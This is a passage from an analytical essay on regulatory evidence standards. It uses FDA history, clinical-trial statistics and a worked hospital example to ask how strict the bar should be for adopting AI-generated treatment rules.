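The estimate of harm is weaker still. It came from the FDA's database of voluntary reports, which includes a death only if someone suspected the drug and told the agency. For Vioxx, an arthritis painkiller that Merck sold from 1999 to 2004, the database yielded an estimate of 1,349 deaths. David Graham, a safety scientist at the FDA, and his colleagues compared members of a large California health plan who took Vioxx with members who took other painkillers. In 2005 they estimated that the drug had caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease nationwide. About 44% of such cases are fatal, which would mean roughly 39,000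 to 62,000 deaths.

Philipson and colleagues assumed that each person who died from Vioxx lost 16.2 years of life. At that rate, even the lower figure means about 627,000 years lost, twice the largest benefit they had found for the whole programme. An FDA official, Sandra Kweder, objected that Graham's figures came from a mathematical model built on assumptions. It is also unclear whether a slower review would have kept Vioxx off the market. If it wouldn't have, user fees didn't cause most of these deaths. The evidence therefore doesn't settle whether faster review has helped patients overall, because the answer depends on one drug. A single bad decision that affects millions of people can cancel an institution's gains from dozens of good decisions.

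In a 2008 paper, *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, Harvard political scientist Daniel Carpenter and two colleagues showed that the FDA approved an unusual number of drugs in the last weeks before its review deadlines. Compared with drugs approved at other times, those approved in the final two months before a deadline had 5.5 times the odds of the company later withdrawing them for safety reasons and 4.4 times the odds of later receiving the FDA's most serious warning.

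Few drugs are withdrawn, so these figures are imprecise. The margin of error for withdrawals ran from 1.3 to 27.8. FDA staff also disputed how the researchers classified some of the drugs. A larger 2012 study by Carpenter and other colleagues again linked approvals just before the deadline to withdrawals, severe warnings and safety alerts.

The main objection is that the FDA did not assign drugs to dates at random. Reviewers decide easy cases early, so the drugs still waiting near a deadline may be the ones with the most worrying data. But regulators also hurry before informal deadlines, such as the end of the year, that have nothing to do with how difficult a drug is to review. Across the United States, the European Union, Japan, China and South Korea, 18.6% of approvals fall in December, more than double the average for other months. Drugs approved just before these informal deadlines have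 more serious side effects, including more deaths, even after adjustment for the type of disease and the year, which difficulty alone is unlikely to explain.

The two sets of findings are compatible. User fees pay for more reviewers, who can examine the same evidence in less time, while a deadline can make reviewers stop before they have finished. Carpenter's later study found signs in the records of the FDA's advisory committees that deadlines cut into discussion late in a review. An institution that wants faster decisions about AI-generated policies would do better to hire more reviewers than to set a deadline.

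Speed doesn't always require less evidence, either. *Peltzman Revisited* credits the accelerated approval of vaccines in 2020 with unprecedented net benefits to health and the wider economy. The FDA authorised those vaccines after randomised trials with tens of thousands of participants. Companies saved time by overlapping steps they normally take in sequence, such as manufacturing doses before the trials finished. That was expensive, since they would have had to discard the doses if a vaccine had failed.

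### Who gets the blame

At the 1973 hearings, Senator Nelson repeatedly challenged Peltzman to name one important drug that Americans lacked, and told him that his case failed if he could not. Peltzman mentioned practolol and one other drug but, as an economist, declined to argue about their medical merits. Much of the loss in his estimate came from drugs that companies had never developed, so he could not have named them or the patients who might have taken them.

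Officials learn from how Congress treats them. Alexander Schmidt, who led the FDA in the mid-1970s, said his staff couldn't count all the hearings Congress had held on the approval of bad drugs, but couldn't find one in the agency's whole history about a failure to approve a good one.

The economist Alex Tabarrok develops the point in *A Deadly Caution* (2015), an essay for the Foundation for Economic Education, which favours free markets. Newspapers can describe the people who died because the FDA approved a bad drug, but those who died because it failed to approve a good one are "buried in an invisible graveyard". A regulator protecting its reputation will therefore delay more than patients' interests justify. Tabarrok adds that mistaken approvals get corrected because doctors and researchers keep studying approved drugs, whereas a rejected drug usually disappears and nobody discovers the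 mistake.

In *The Proper Role of the FDA for the 21st Century*, Gulfo, Briggeman and Roberts (2016) argue that fear of blame made the FDA steadily more restrictive over the previous 20 years. Their main complaint is that it demands large trials measuring survival and other outcomes when the law requires only proof of safety and effect. Trials did get longer in that period, but the FDA also came to approve drugs on the basis of fewer trials, which is not what we would expect if it were growing more afraid.

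Victims of haste are generally easier to identify than victims of delay, but this also depends on the kind of harm. Doctors could identify thalidomide's victims because the birth defects it caused were otherwise very rare. Vioxx caused heart attacks, which are common, so few families could know whether the drug was responsible. Victims of delay can also become visible if they organise, as people with AIDS did in 1988. Seidman gives the example of mining, where people will spend almost any amount to rescue a trapped miner but comparatively little on safety measures that would save more lives. The same bias leads to too little protection against hazards whose victims are anonymous.

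In the hospital example, adopting a bad rule would cause about 250 extra deaths a year among 100,000 patients, and rejecting a good one would fail to prevent about 500. No one could identify which patients died because of either error, but the board would face more blame for adopting a bad rule. The family of any patient who died under the AI system's rule could blame the rule, even if the patient would have died anyway, while few people would think to blame a rule the hospital had always used.

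Tabarrok's claim that false adoptions correct themselves is too optimistic. Vioxx stayed on sale for five years. More importantly, the claim assumes that somebody will keep testing a drug after it reaches the market, but a company that can already sell its drug has little to gain from a trial that might show it doesn't work. The AI Now Institute cites the legal scholar Amy Kapczynski, who argues that people knew little about how drugs worked until a regulator gave companies a reason to find out. If she is right, some of the evidence that critics want sooner would never be produced under a weaker standard.

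That incentive works only if companies can afford to meet the standard. If a trial would cost more than a drug for a rare disease could earn, the company will drop the drug. Nobody will then learn whether it worked, so a standard that is too high can leave people as ignorant as one that is too low.

### How good established practice is

Delay does little harm if established practice is good, but a great deal if that practice is useless or harmful. Most institutions have never checked which is true of their own. The FDA had to check after 1962, when Congress told it to review the effectiveness of drugs it had allowed onto the market since 1938 on evidence of safety alone.

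About 4,000 of those drugs were still on sale. The National Academy of Sciences set up 30 panels of six experts each, which worked from 1966 to 1969 and assessed some 3,400 formulations with 16,000 approved uses. The panels found only 12% of the drugs effective for all their uses, according to the FDA's *Celebrating 50 Years of Drug Regulations*. By 1984 the FDA had reached final decisions on most of the products. It judged 2,225 effective and 1,051, about a third of the total, not effective.

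This looks very different from Peltzman's finding that there was little waste before 1962. He had checked that finding against the ratings of three groups of experts, who judged fewer than 10% of new drugs ineffective. Part of the gap comes from what each side counted. A drug with one proven use and four unproven ones would not be among the 12%, but an expert would hardly call it ineffective. That doesn't explain the 1,051 products that failed altogether, which suggest that doctors had kept buying many drugs without good evidence for them.

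Panalba, one of these drugs, was a combination of two antibiotics, tetracycline and novobiocin, that Upjohn had sold since 1957. The panels objected to dozens of products that combined antibiotics in fixed proportions, as Mintz (1969) reported in *FDA and Panalba*. A patient who needed only one of the two drugs was exposed to the side effects of both. Upjohn went to court to keep Panalba on sale, and the FDA didn't get it off the market until 1970, after thirteen years in which ordinary use had not corrected the error.

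The panels ran no trials and relied on published research, what companies sent them and their own experience. They often rated a use as "possibly" or "probably" effective because nobody had studied it properly, so many of the drugs that fell short may have worked. The review is therefore stronger evidence for Kapczynski's point than for the uselessness of old drugs, because it showed that companies that had never had to prove their products worked had often not found out whether they did.

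Randomised trials of established practices give more direct evidence. Vinay Prasad, who later announced the FDA's single-trial default, led a 2013 survey called *A Decade of Reversal*, which covered every original article that the *New England Journal of Medicine* published from 2001 to 2010. Of the 363 articles that tested a practice already in use, 146 (40%) showed it to be no better than a simpler or older alternative, or worse, a result the researchers call a medical reversal. Another 138 (38%) supported the practice, and the rest were inconclusive.

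In 2019 Diana Herrera-Perez, Prasad and others extended the search to three leading medical journals. They went through more than 3,000 randomised trials and found 396 reversals. Heart disease accounted for a fifth of the reversals, and drugs for a third. The reversals make up about 13% of the trials, but this is not a failure rate for established practice, because many of the trials tested new treatments.

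The 40% is not a failure rate for medicine as a whole either, because researchers are more likely to test a practice they already doubt, and a leading journal is more likely to publish a trial that overturns a practice. Researchers don't run trials on practices that obviously work, such as stopping severe bleeding during surgery. Other practices have gone untested because everyone who might test them believes in them or earns money from them, and these could be worse than average. The surveys show that hundreds of accepted practices were wrong, but an institution can't work out from them how likely its own practice is to be wrong.

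Reversals also show how long a mistaken change in practice can last. In 2001 a trial at one Belgian hospital found that tightly controlling blood sugar reduced deaths among surgical patients in intensive care, and many hospitals took up the practice. But a 2009 trial of about 6,100 patients in several countries found that 27.5% of those under tight control died within 90 days, compared with 24.9% of those under looser control. By then many units had replaced the older, better practice with tight control on the basis of a single trial.

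### When old practice deserves deference

The blood-sugar case suggests a reason to be careful with practices that are much older than the evidence about them. In 1929 the English writer G. K. Chesterton imagined a reformer who wants to remove a fence across a road because he sees no use for it. A wiser reformer won't let him remove it until he can explain why somebody put it there. The argument is that a practice can reflect knowledge that nobody has written down and that even the people who follow it may not be able to explain.

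The anthropologist Joseph Henrich gives an example in *The Secret of Our Success*. Bitter manioc, a staple root crop in the Amazon, contains substances that release cyanide. Tukanoan people in Colombia scrape, grate and wash the roots, boil the liquid, and leave the solids for two days before baking them, which removes almost all the poison. Boiling alone removes the bitter taste and prevents immediate illness. A sensible person who tried skipping the other steps would save hours of work every day and notice nothing wrong, because the remaining cyanide does its damage over years. Few people who follow the full procedure could say what each step is for.

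This argument is strong when a practice has long survived in conditions like today's, and when those who got it wrong suffered enough for others to notice or for the bad version to die out. It is stronger still when a change could cause slow or rare harm that a short trial could miss. It also applies when a practice depends on many other practices. For example, a hospital's treatment rule may work better than it looks on paper because nurses have learned which patients it suits badly and call a doctor sooner for them.

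A practice's survival is weak evidence in its favour when people could not have learned from its failures. Doctors bled patients for some two thousand years, and the practice survived because many patients recovered anyway. The survival of the hospital's old rule is weak evidence for the same reason, since no ward would notice if it were worse than the proposed one. Survival also counts for little if the practice began recently, if the conditions it suited have changed, or if someone profits from keeping it.

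A board can usually find out when its present rule began, what evidence supported it then, and whether anyone would have noticed if it had failed. If the answers are poor, the rule deserves no more trust than the proposal that would replace it. Even if they are good, the board doesn't have to work out what unwritten knowledge the rule contains. It can compare the new rule with the old one as staff actually carry it out, workarounds included, because any unwritten knowledge that affects the outcome will show up in the old rule's results. The comparison has to last long enough for slow harms to appear. Boiled manioc can cause cyanide poisoning that takes years to show, so a two-week trial would have found it just as safe as manioc prepared the traditional way, and quicker to make.

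## Calculating how much evidence the stakes require

Suppose the hospital board has looked into its present rule and found no special reason to trust it. It still has to decide how confident it must be in the AI system's rule before switching. That depends on how many lives the new rule would save if it works and how many deaths it would cause if it fails.

### The break-even probability

Call the gain from a working proposal B, the cost of a failing one H, and the probability that the proposal works p. Adopting it gains B with probability p and costs H with probability 1 − p, so on average adoption does more good than harm when

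p × B > (1 − p) × H, which rearranges to p > H / (B + H).

In the hospital example, B is 500 deaths averted a year and H is 250 deaths added a year, so the break-even probability is 250 / 750, or one third. If the board thinks the rule has a 50% chance of working, adopting it averts 0.5 × 500 − 0.5 × 250 = 125 deaths a year in expectation. If the board puts the chance at 20%, adopting it adds 100 deaths a year in expectation.

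The one third is a threshold for the probability that the rule works, not a significance level.

B and H must be in the same units, and people disagree about whether a death the institution causes should count for more than one it fails to prevent. If the board counts each extra death under a failing rule as two, H becomes 500 and the break-even rises to one half. Viscusi and Zeckhauser argue in *Regulating Ambiguous Risks* (2015) that the FDA gives far too much weight to errors of commission.

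The extra weight is harder to apply to individual patients. *Russian roulette* (Gelman and Mikhaeil, 2025) examines proposals to express "first do no harm" by weighting a patient killed more heavily than a patient saved, and shows that this can lead to a paradoxical recommendation. A new rule at the hospital that averts 500 deaths on net might save 500 people and kill nobody, or it might save 1,500 and kill 1,000 others who would have lived under the old rule. If killing counts double, the board should adopt the rule in the first case and reject it in the second. But the death rate is 4.5% in both, so the board could not tell from an ordinary trial which case it was in. Counting net deaths avoids the problem because it treats both cases the same.

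### Adding a trial

The board can also test the rule before deciding. To compare the options, suppose the rule has a 50% chance of working and the decision matters for five years, or 500,000 patients, after which a better treatment will replace both rules. Adopting the rule at once averts 5 × 125 = 625 deaths in expectation.

A trial needs enough patients in each arm (the group on the old rule and the group on the new one) to detect a fall from 5.0% to 4.5%. For a one-sided significance level of 2.5% and 80% power, the standard formula gives

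(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.045 × 0.955) / 0.005² ≈ 28,400 patients per arm.

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. If every patient in the network takes part, the trial enrols its 56,800 patients in just under seven months, which leaves 443,200 patients to treat afterwards.

If the rule works, the 28,400 trial patients who follow it have 142 fewer deaths. The rule then has an 80% chance of passing, and if it passes, it averts another 2,216 deaths among later patients. The expected total is 142 + 0.8 × 2,216 ≈ 1,915 deaths averted.

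If the new rule is worse than the old one, it causes 71 extra deaths during the trial. It has less than a 1 in 2,000 chance of passing the trial, because it would have to look clearly better than the old rule. That chance adds about half a death in expectation, for a total of about 72. The average of the two cases is (1,915 − 72) / 2, or about 920 deaths averted.

Suppose the board runs the same trial but adopts the new rule if its patients have any fewer deaths. A working rule passes 99.7% of the time and averts about 2,350 deaths. A failing rule passes by chance 8.8% of the time, so its expected harm is about 170 deaths. The average across the two cases is about 1,090 deaths averted, 170 more than under the conventional standard.

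The conventional test does worse because it requires about 100 fewer deaths in the new rule's arm, out of roughly 1,400. One working rule in five misses that mark by bad luck. On average, this strictness leads to about 220 deaths by rejecting working rules and prevents about 50 by keeping out failing ones.

The ideal cutoff lies in between. After the trial, the board can update its 50% estimate that the rule works and adopt the rule if the new probability exceeds one third. The probability exceeds one third when the death rate under the new rule is at least 0.1 percentage points lower, or about 28 fewer deaths in its arm. A rule that made no difference would pass this test about 29% of the time. The expected gain is about 1,115 deaths averted, close to the 1,250 that the board could expect if it knew today whether the rule worked.

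The calculation so far leaves out the money and effort of switching. If the money needed to retrain the staff could save 50 lives a year elsewhere, the board should subtract 50 from B and add 50 to H, which raises the break-even to 40%.

### What changes the ranking

The table gives the expected number of deaths averted over five years under different assumptions, rounded to the nearest five. A negative number means extra deaths.

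| | Adopt at once | Trial, 2.5% level | Trial, any positive result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic example | 625 | 920 | 1,090 |
| A failing rule adds 1,000 deaths a year | −1,250 | 815 | 1,035 |
| A failing rule adds 1,500 deaths a year, but the trial can detect only 250 | −2,500 | 745 | 670 |
| The rule has a 10% chance of working | −875 | 125 | 85 |
| The trial takes two years | 625 | 635 | 750 |

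If a failing rule would add 1,000 deaths a year, the break-even probability is two thirds and adopting it at once is a bad bet. The looser test is still better than the strict one, because a rule this harmful would almost never come out ahead in a trial of 56,800 people. A bigger danger is therefore a strong reason to run a trial, but it isn't always a reason to demand a more convincing result.

The strict test does better than the loose one, however, if the trial can't detect most of the harm. Suppose the new rule uses a drug that damages the kidneys, and most of the deaths come years later. If the trial detects only 250 of the 1,500 extra deaths a year, the rule is fairly likely to pass by luck, and adopting it would do great harm. The strict test becomes the better choice once the total harm reaches about 1,100 deaths a year. Following patients for longer would be a better remedy if there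 is time.

The strict test also does better when the rule has less than about an 18% chance of working, and a rule that a board picks from a long list of AI-generated ones could easily fall below that. Under about 4%, even the strict trial isn't worth running, because the patients who try the rule lose more than later patients can expect to gain.

In the last row, only some patients take part, so the trial takes two years and everyone else stays on the old rule. The conventional trial is then hardly better than adopting at once, and would be worse if it took much longer. The board could shorten the trial by checking the results as they come in. *Some Bayesian Perspectives on Clinical Trials* (2026) treats when to stop as a decision problem, which statisticians can solve by working backwards from the last point at which the trial could stop.

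### When adoption can't be undone

So far the board has had to choose once between the old rule and the new. It can do better if it can change its mind later. During the two-year trial, 143,200 of the hospital's patients are outside the study. The board could put them on the new rule immediately, since 50% is above the break-even, and return to the old rule if the trial goes badly. That would avert about 180 more deaths in expectation, raising the total from 750 to about 930.

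Some changes don't allow this. A hospital might have to close a specialist unit to follow the new rule, and might not be able to reassemble its staff later. If adoption is permanent, the board has to choose between adopting now, which averts 625 deaths, and waiting for the trial, which averts 750. Economists call the difference of 125 the option value of waiting. It exists because the board can still reject the new rule if the trial shows that it fails.

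The break-even formula leaves this out, so it sets too low a threshold for permanent changes. When a two-year trial is available, the board should adopt the rule permanently and at once only if it has at least a 56% chance of working, compared with 33% when no trial is available.

Waiting has value only if the board will learn something. If nobody is running a trial, it won't, and each year of delay leads to an expected 125 additional deaths. Deaths during the delay are also irreversible, so the permanence of death isn't itself a reason to favour the old rule. The extra caution applies to decisions that the board can't reverse.

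### The best significance level for 25 diseases

In *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015) made a similar calculation for drug trials. For 25 of the leading causes of premature death in the United States, they looked for the combination of trial size and significance level that would do patients the least expected harm.

They assume that a drug either has side effects and no benefit, or improves the outcome by one eighth of a standard deviation, a modest effect. Each has a 50% chance. If N people have the disease and the trial has n patients per arm, the costs are:

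| | Cost of the wrong decision | Cost of the trial itself |
|---|---|---|
| The drug doesn't work | N × c₁ if the FDA approves it | n × c₁ |
| The drug works | N × c₂ if the FDA rejects it | n × 0.00004 × N × c₂ |

Here c₁ is the harm that a useless drug does to each patient, and c₂ is the harm each patient suffers by going without a good one. The trial itself does some harm whether or not the drug works. If the drug is useless, the patients who take it in the trial suffer its side effects. If it works, each extra patient per arm delays it for everybody, so a trial with 1,000 patients per arm does 4% as much harm as rejecting the drug.

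The values for both harms come from a national study of the burden of disease, which rates conditions from 0 (full health) to 1 (death). Mild anaemia scores 0.005 and the last phase of cancer without medication scores 0.519. To set c₂, Montazerhodjat and Lo weight a disease's years of disability by these scores, add its deaths, and divide by the number of people who had the disease or died of it. They set c₁ at 0.07 for every drug, using the study's figures for harm from medical treatment.

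The best cutoff then follows from a short formula. Let s be the number of standard errors by which a working drug should beat the control in the trial, and let r be p × c₂ divided by (1 − p) × c₁. The FDA should approve the drug if it beats the control by more than

s / 2 − ln(r) / s standard errors.

If r is 1, the cutoff is halfway between the expected scores of a useless drug and a working drug. A deadlier disease raises r and lowers the cutoff. For pancreatic cancer, s is 2.83 and r is about 10, so the cutoff is roughly 1.42 − 0.82 = 0.60. The exact cutoff is 0.587, compared with the conventional 1.96, and a useless drug would exceed it 27.9% of the time.

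| Disease | c₂ | Best trial size per arm | Best significance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 1,027 | 27.9% |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 1,300 | 16.6% |
| Hypertensive heart disease | 0.27 | 1,633 | 8.1% |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 2,414 | 1.2% |

The best significance level was above 2.5% for 20 of the 25 diseases. The exceptions were prostate cancer, breast cancer, diabetes, chronic kidney disease and COPD. The best power was above 98% for every disease but one, so these trials would rarely miss a working drug. Montazerhodjat and Lo also calculated what kind of disease would make the usual standard of 2.5% and 90% power the best choice. It would be mild, with a severity of 0.02, and rare, affecting about 17,500 Americans.

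The *Journal of Econometrics* version, *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019), puts the best level at 23.9% to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2% to 1.5% for prostate cancer. The original 27.9% for pancreatic cancer is just above the later range, but the contrast between the two diseases remains.

### Objections to the model

The estimates of harm are the easiest part of the calculation to dispute. A single figure for side effects is crude, since some cancer drugs are far more toxic than others. The severity figures are averages over everyone with the disease. COPD gets a strict 1.5% threshold because most of the 32 million people counted as having it are not close to death. Someone in the last stage of COPD might reasonably want the looser standard used for pancreatic cancer.

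A more serious problem is that the model counts the whole burden of the disease as the loss from rejecting a working drug, as if the drug were a cure. Yet the model also assumes that a working drug has only a modest effect. If a drug for pancreatic cancer removed a tenth of the burden, c₂ would be 0.071, and the same formulas would give a best level of about 3.6% instead of 27.9%.

Montazerhodjat and Lo accept that people will disagree about how much harm each error does. They suggest that a board of patient representatives, perhaps joined by doctors, carers and companies, estimate the harms and advise the FDA, which would make the decision itself. They also think stating these estimates openly is better than leaving them implicit in a fixed 2.5% threshold. That is a good reply, because a regulator who refuses to quantify the harms still trades one error against the other.

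Researchers have since asked patients directly. In *Use of Bayesian decision analysis to maximize value*, Chaudhuri, Ben Chaouch and colleagues studied people with Parkinson's disease. Those who had received deep brain stimulation, which uses electrodes implanted in the brain, would accept more risk for a more effective treatment, which implied a looser significance level. In *Use of Bayesian decision analysis in the design of patient-centered clinical trials*, Ben Chaouch, Xu and colleagues (2025) applied the method to devices for kidney failure. Surveys like these can establish what patients want, though patients with the same disease may want different things.

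A rival model gives much less extreme answers. UCLA Anderson Review's *A Tool to Make FDA Drug Approval Practices Transparent* describes a model by Fernanda Bravo, Taylor Corcoran and Elisa Long that includes 14 features of each disease, such as how many other drugs are in development, how long trials take, and how soon doctors would discover that an approved drug was ineffective. The best significance levels in their model are 6.3% for HIV, 4.6% for breast cancer and 2.3% for high blood pressure.

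For breast cancer, a 2017 study by Lo and others recommended 17.6%, according to UCLA Anderson Review, whereas the 2015 paper had put it at 1.35%. Much the same method gave answers on both sides of 2.5% for one disease, depending on which patients and harms were included. I would not copy any of these percentages into another institution's rules. The more reliable finding is that the best test is looser when rejection does more harm relative to adoption.

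Another objection is that a drug doesn't simply work or fail. Gelman (2026), in *Why and how to do Bayes for clinical trials*, argues that effects vary between people and over time, and that the question is how large they are. Montazerhodjat and Lo reply that their method can handle more than two outcomes if someone assigns a loss to each.

The hospital example has the same weakness, but its main conclusion still holds when the effect can take any value. Suppose the board expects most new rules to make little difference and thinks that good and bad effects are equally likely. After a positive trial result, the board's best estimate of the effect will always be positive, though smaller than the result itself. If the board counts every death equally and switching has no drawbacks, it should still adopt the new rule after any positive result. It can justify a stricter cutoff only if it has reason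 to think that new rules do harm on average, that this rule causes harm the trial can't measure, or that switching itself has drawbacks.

The prior probability matters as much as the stakes. If a pancreatic cancer drug has a 60% chance of working, the best significance level rises from 27.9% to 51.2%, and by the model's formula the best trial shrinks to about 690 patients per arm. The formula gives a level of about 11% for a 30% chance and about 4% for a 10% chance, so someone who wants a particular answer could get it by choosing the prior.

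Montazerhodjat and Lo chose a prior of 50% because researchers are supposed to run a trial only when they are unsure which treatment is better. They concede that ignoring better information is inefficient, and say that the FDA is uniquely able to supply that information because it sees confidential data from the whole industry. Those data include the failures, so in fields where most drugs fail, an informed prior would bring the best significance level back down towards the conventional one.

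The model also holds the supply of drugs fixed. Tabarrok argues in an essay for the Foundation for Economic Education that it therefore understates the harm done by caution, because expensive trials discourage companies from developing drugs. But an easier test would also give companies more reason to submit weak drugs, which would lower the prior.

### When no one can agree on a prior

The board's members may disagree about how likely the AI system's rule is to work. A doctor who has seen similar rules fail might say 10%, and the engineer who built the system might say 80%. Averaging their answers would produce a number that neither believes.

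Charles Manski, an economist at Northwestern University, recommends minimax regret in such cases. The idea goes back to the statistician Leonard Savage. Regret is the difference between the result of a choice and the best result possible given how things really are. The board works out the largest regret each option could lead to, then picks the option whose largest regret is smallest. To do this, the board needs to know B and H, but not the probability that the rule works.

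For the hospital over five years, the regrets in deaths are:

| | If the rule works | If the rule fails | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the old rule | 2,500 | 0 | 2,500 |
| Adopt at once | 0 | 1,250 | 1,250 |
| Trial, 2.5% level | 585 | 70 | 585 |
| Trial, any positive result | 150 | 170 | 170 |

The trial with the loose standard has the smallest maximum regret, so the doctor and the engineer could both accept it without settling their argument. The usual alternative is to choose the option with the least bad worst case. That always favours the old rule here, even if the new one could save 4,000 lives a year, because the old rule can't lead to more than 5,000 deaths a year and the new one might.

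Manski also points out that an institution can treat some people differently from others. If the hospital can't run a trial, it could put a fraction f of its patients on the new rule. Its yearly regret is then 500 × (1 − f) if the rule works and 250 × f if the rule fails. The worst-case regret is smallest when these two are equal, which happens at f = 2/3, where both are about 167. In general the fraction is B / (B + H), which is one minus the break-even probability. If the hospital chooses these patients at random, it also gets a rough trial with arms of unequal size.

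Minimax regret has its own weaknesses. Someone still has to decide which outcomes are possible, and a far-fetched outcome counts as much as a likely one. If a board member insists that a failing rule could add 1,000 deaths a year, the fraction falls from two thirds to one third, however unlikely those deaths are. Adding an option that nobody wants can also change which of the others ranks first. The method is useful when people can agree on a plausible range of effects but not on probabilities within it. If the board has decent evidence about how often similar rules work, it should use that evidence.

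### What the FDA allows

The FDA's January 2026 draft guidance on Bayesian trials treats the prior as a distribution over possible effects. It lets companies define success as Pr(d > a) > c, where d is the size of the drug's effect, a is the smallest effect worth having, and c is the threshold this probability must exceed after the trial. The hospital's rule for interpreting its trial has the same form, with a = 0 and c = 1/3.

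The guidance describes three ways to choose a and c. A company can set them so that an ineffective drug has only a 2.5% chance of passing, which suits trials that use little outside information. If the prior accurately reflects what people know, the company and the agency can ask whether the remaining chance that the drug is ineffective is small enough. Or they can choose the criterion that minimises expected loss, counting the harm of both approving an ineffective drug and rejecting an effective one. Montazerhodjat and Lo use this last method.

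The FDA illustrates the direct approach with a probability of 98%. By the break-even formula, requiring 98% implies that a false adoption is 49 times as bad as a false rejection. That ratio may be right for a sleeping pill with dangerous side effects, but it would be very hard to justify for the hospital's rule.

The draft isn't binding, but it recommends that companies specify and justify the prior before the trial, and simulate what would happen if the prior were badly wrong, including if the drug does nothing. The prior can draw on earlier trials. For example, the main trial of Rebyota, a treatment made from donated gut bacteria that prevents repeat infections, formally included the results of a smaller study. The prior can also be sceptical, which the FDA considers natural when several closely related drugs have failed. An institution could likewise use a sceptical prior for an AI system's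 proposals if earlier ones had done badly.

In *FDA Draft Guidance for the Use of Bayesian Methods in Clinical Trials* (JAMA, March 2026), Gelman, van Zwet and Więcek welcomed the draft. The FDA no longer insists on controlling the false-positive rate when the prior contains real information, which they called a major break from the past. That rate is calculated by assuming the drug has no effect at all, which good prior evidence may already make unlikely. They proposed that researchers should state the prior clearly and that readers should be able to see how much it changed the result.

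They also want the FDA to use these methods for its own decisions. In a survey of 912 applications that they cite, the agency did not consistently refer to its earlier reasoning, and it approved some drugs on a second review because officials had reinterpreted the same evidence. An explicit prior and threshold would make such inconsistencies easier to spot.

Sander Greenland, an epidemiologist and statistician at UCLA, told Undark (*Why the FDA Is Embracing Old Math for New Drugs*, 2026) that researchers might use priors to skew their results in the direction they want. In a separate JAMA comment, Scott Evans and three co-authors warned that priors chosen by companies would make trials less objective and that some of the assumptions can't be verified. Gelman replied that a bad prior does give bad answers, so researchers should also report the result without it. He added that a large, clean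 trial will give much the same answer with or without the prior.

The option that minimises expected loss is the least developed. Witold Więcek, who co-wrote the JAMA paper, noted on Gelman's blog that the guidance covers it in a single generic paragraph, and he found it hard to imagine anyone confidently building a trial on that. The company and the FDA would have to agree on both the prior and the loss from each kind of error. The June 2026 draft on substantial evidence also ties the significance level to the prior without giving a formula.

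A hospital board can do this calculation without waiting for the FDA. If it is judging its own AI system, it should write down its prior and how bad each of the two possible errors would be before the trial starts, then report the result for a sceptic's prior alongside its own. In the hospital's trial, a sceptic with a prior of 10% would require the death rate to fall by about 0.2 percentage points, compared with 0.1 for someone with a prior of 50%. A fall of 0.3 points would satisfy both.

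## Adjusting the bar when an AI system makes the proposal

The doctor on the hospital's board gave the AI system's rule a 10% chance of working, and the engineer who built the system gave it 80%. A rule has the same effect on patients whoever wrote it, and a randomised trial measures that effect without anyone needing to know the author, so it isn't obvious that the rule's origin should affect either estimate. But every trial leaves some doubt, which people settle by considering how often such proposals work, how many others the proposer threw away, how good the argument sounds and who gains from adoption. AI can change the answer to each of these questions.

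### How many proposals are any good

The table of 1,000 drugs that illustrated the two-trials rule was one case of a general formula. If p is the prior probability that a proposal works, then among proposals that pass a test, the share that work is

p × power / (p × power + (1 − p) × significance level).

The table applies this to 1,000 proposals, with each trial run at the 2.5% level and 80% power.

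| Share that work before testing | Working proposals that pass one trial | Useless proposals that pass one trial | Share of passing proposals that work | The same share after a second independent trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 400 | 12.5 | 97% | 99.9% |
| 10% | 80 | 22.5 | 78% | 99% |
| 1% | 8 | 24.75 | 24% | 91% |
| 0.1% | 0.8 | 25 | 3% | 51% |

The useless proposals here have no effect. Harmful ones pass less than 2.5% of the time, so including some in the pool would slightly improve the figures.

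If AI lets people write ten times as many proposals and the same fraction of them work, the shares in the table don't change. The institution makes ten times as many false adoptions, but also ten times as many good ones. A larger number of proposals is a reason to raise the bar only if the fraction that work falls. It may well fall, because drafting a proposal used to take weeks, and people seldom spend weeks on an idea they think is hopeless. It could also rise, if the AI system is better than people at finding what works. To know which has happened, an institution has to track how many proposals it receives and how many of them work.

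When only 1% of proposals work, about three rules that don't work pass one ordinary trial for every good rule that passes. Requiring a second trial raises the share of passing rules that work from 24% to 91%, but rejects another 1.6 of the ten good rules on average. As in the drug example, one trial of twice the size at a stricter significance level would reject fewer good rules.

Testing capacity is the tighter limit. The hospital network's trial needs 56,800 patients, so the network can run fewer than two such trials a year, and 1,000 of them would take more than 500 years. Most AI-generated rules will therefore never reach a trial, and the board's main decision is which ones to test. Suppose it has a cheap screen that passes half of the working rules and 5% of the useless ones. If 1% of 1,000 rules work, the screen reduces the pool to about 55 rules and raises the share that work to 9%.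 That is still far too many rules to test, and the screen has rejected five that work.

### The best of many

Suppose the AI system writes 20 rules, none of which makes any difference, and the network tests each in its own trial of 56,800 patients. Some will look better than the old rule by luck. On average, the best of the 20 will appear to cut the death rate by about 0.34 percentage points, and there is a 40% chance that at least one will pass at the 2.5% level. A board that saw only the best rule's result would think it excellent. Even the sceptic with a prior of 10%, who wanted a fall of 0.2 points, would accept it.

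Picking the highest-scoring candidate means picking partly for luck, which doesn't carry over to the next group of patients. Even when all the candidates are good, the winner is less good than it looked. An AI system makes the problem worse mainly by making candidates easy to generate, and it may discard thousands without anyone seeing them.

If the board knows there were 20 candidates, it can use the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 2.5% significance level by 20 to give 0.125%. Often the board won't know the number, and a simpler remedy is to choose the best candidate on one set of patients and test it on another. The second test covers only one rule, so the usual 2.5% level applies however many candidates there were, though that rule's prior probability can still be low.

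An institution that tests a steady stream of proposals will see some succeed by chance. Sargsyan (2025), in *Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery*, imagines an automated research system that tests 2,000 hypotheses overnight at the 5% level. About 100 would look significant even if all of them were false. Sargsyan's remedy is an error budget. The system starts with a small allowance for error, which shrinks with each test and grows with each discovery, so the threshold tightens when discoveries are rare. In one illustrative sequence, a result with a p-value of 0.048 would have passed at 5% but failed the budget's threshold of about 0.25%. In simulations of 2,000 hypotheses, 41% of reported discoveries were false under a fixed 5% threshold, compared with about 1% under the budget.

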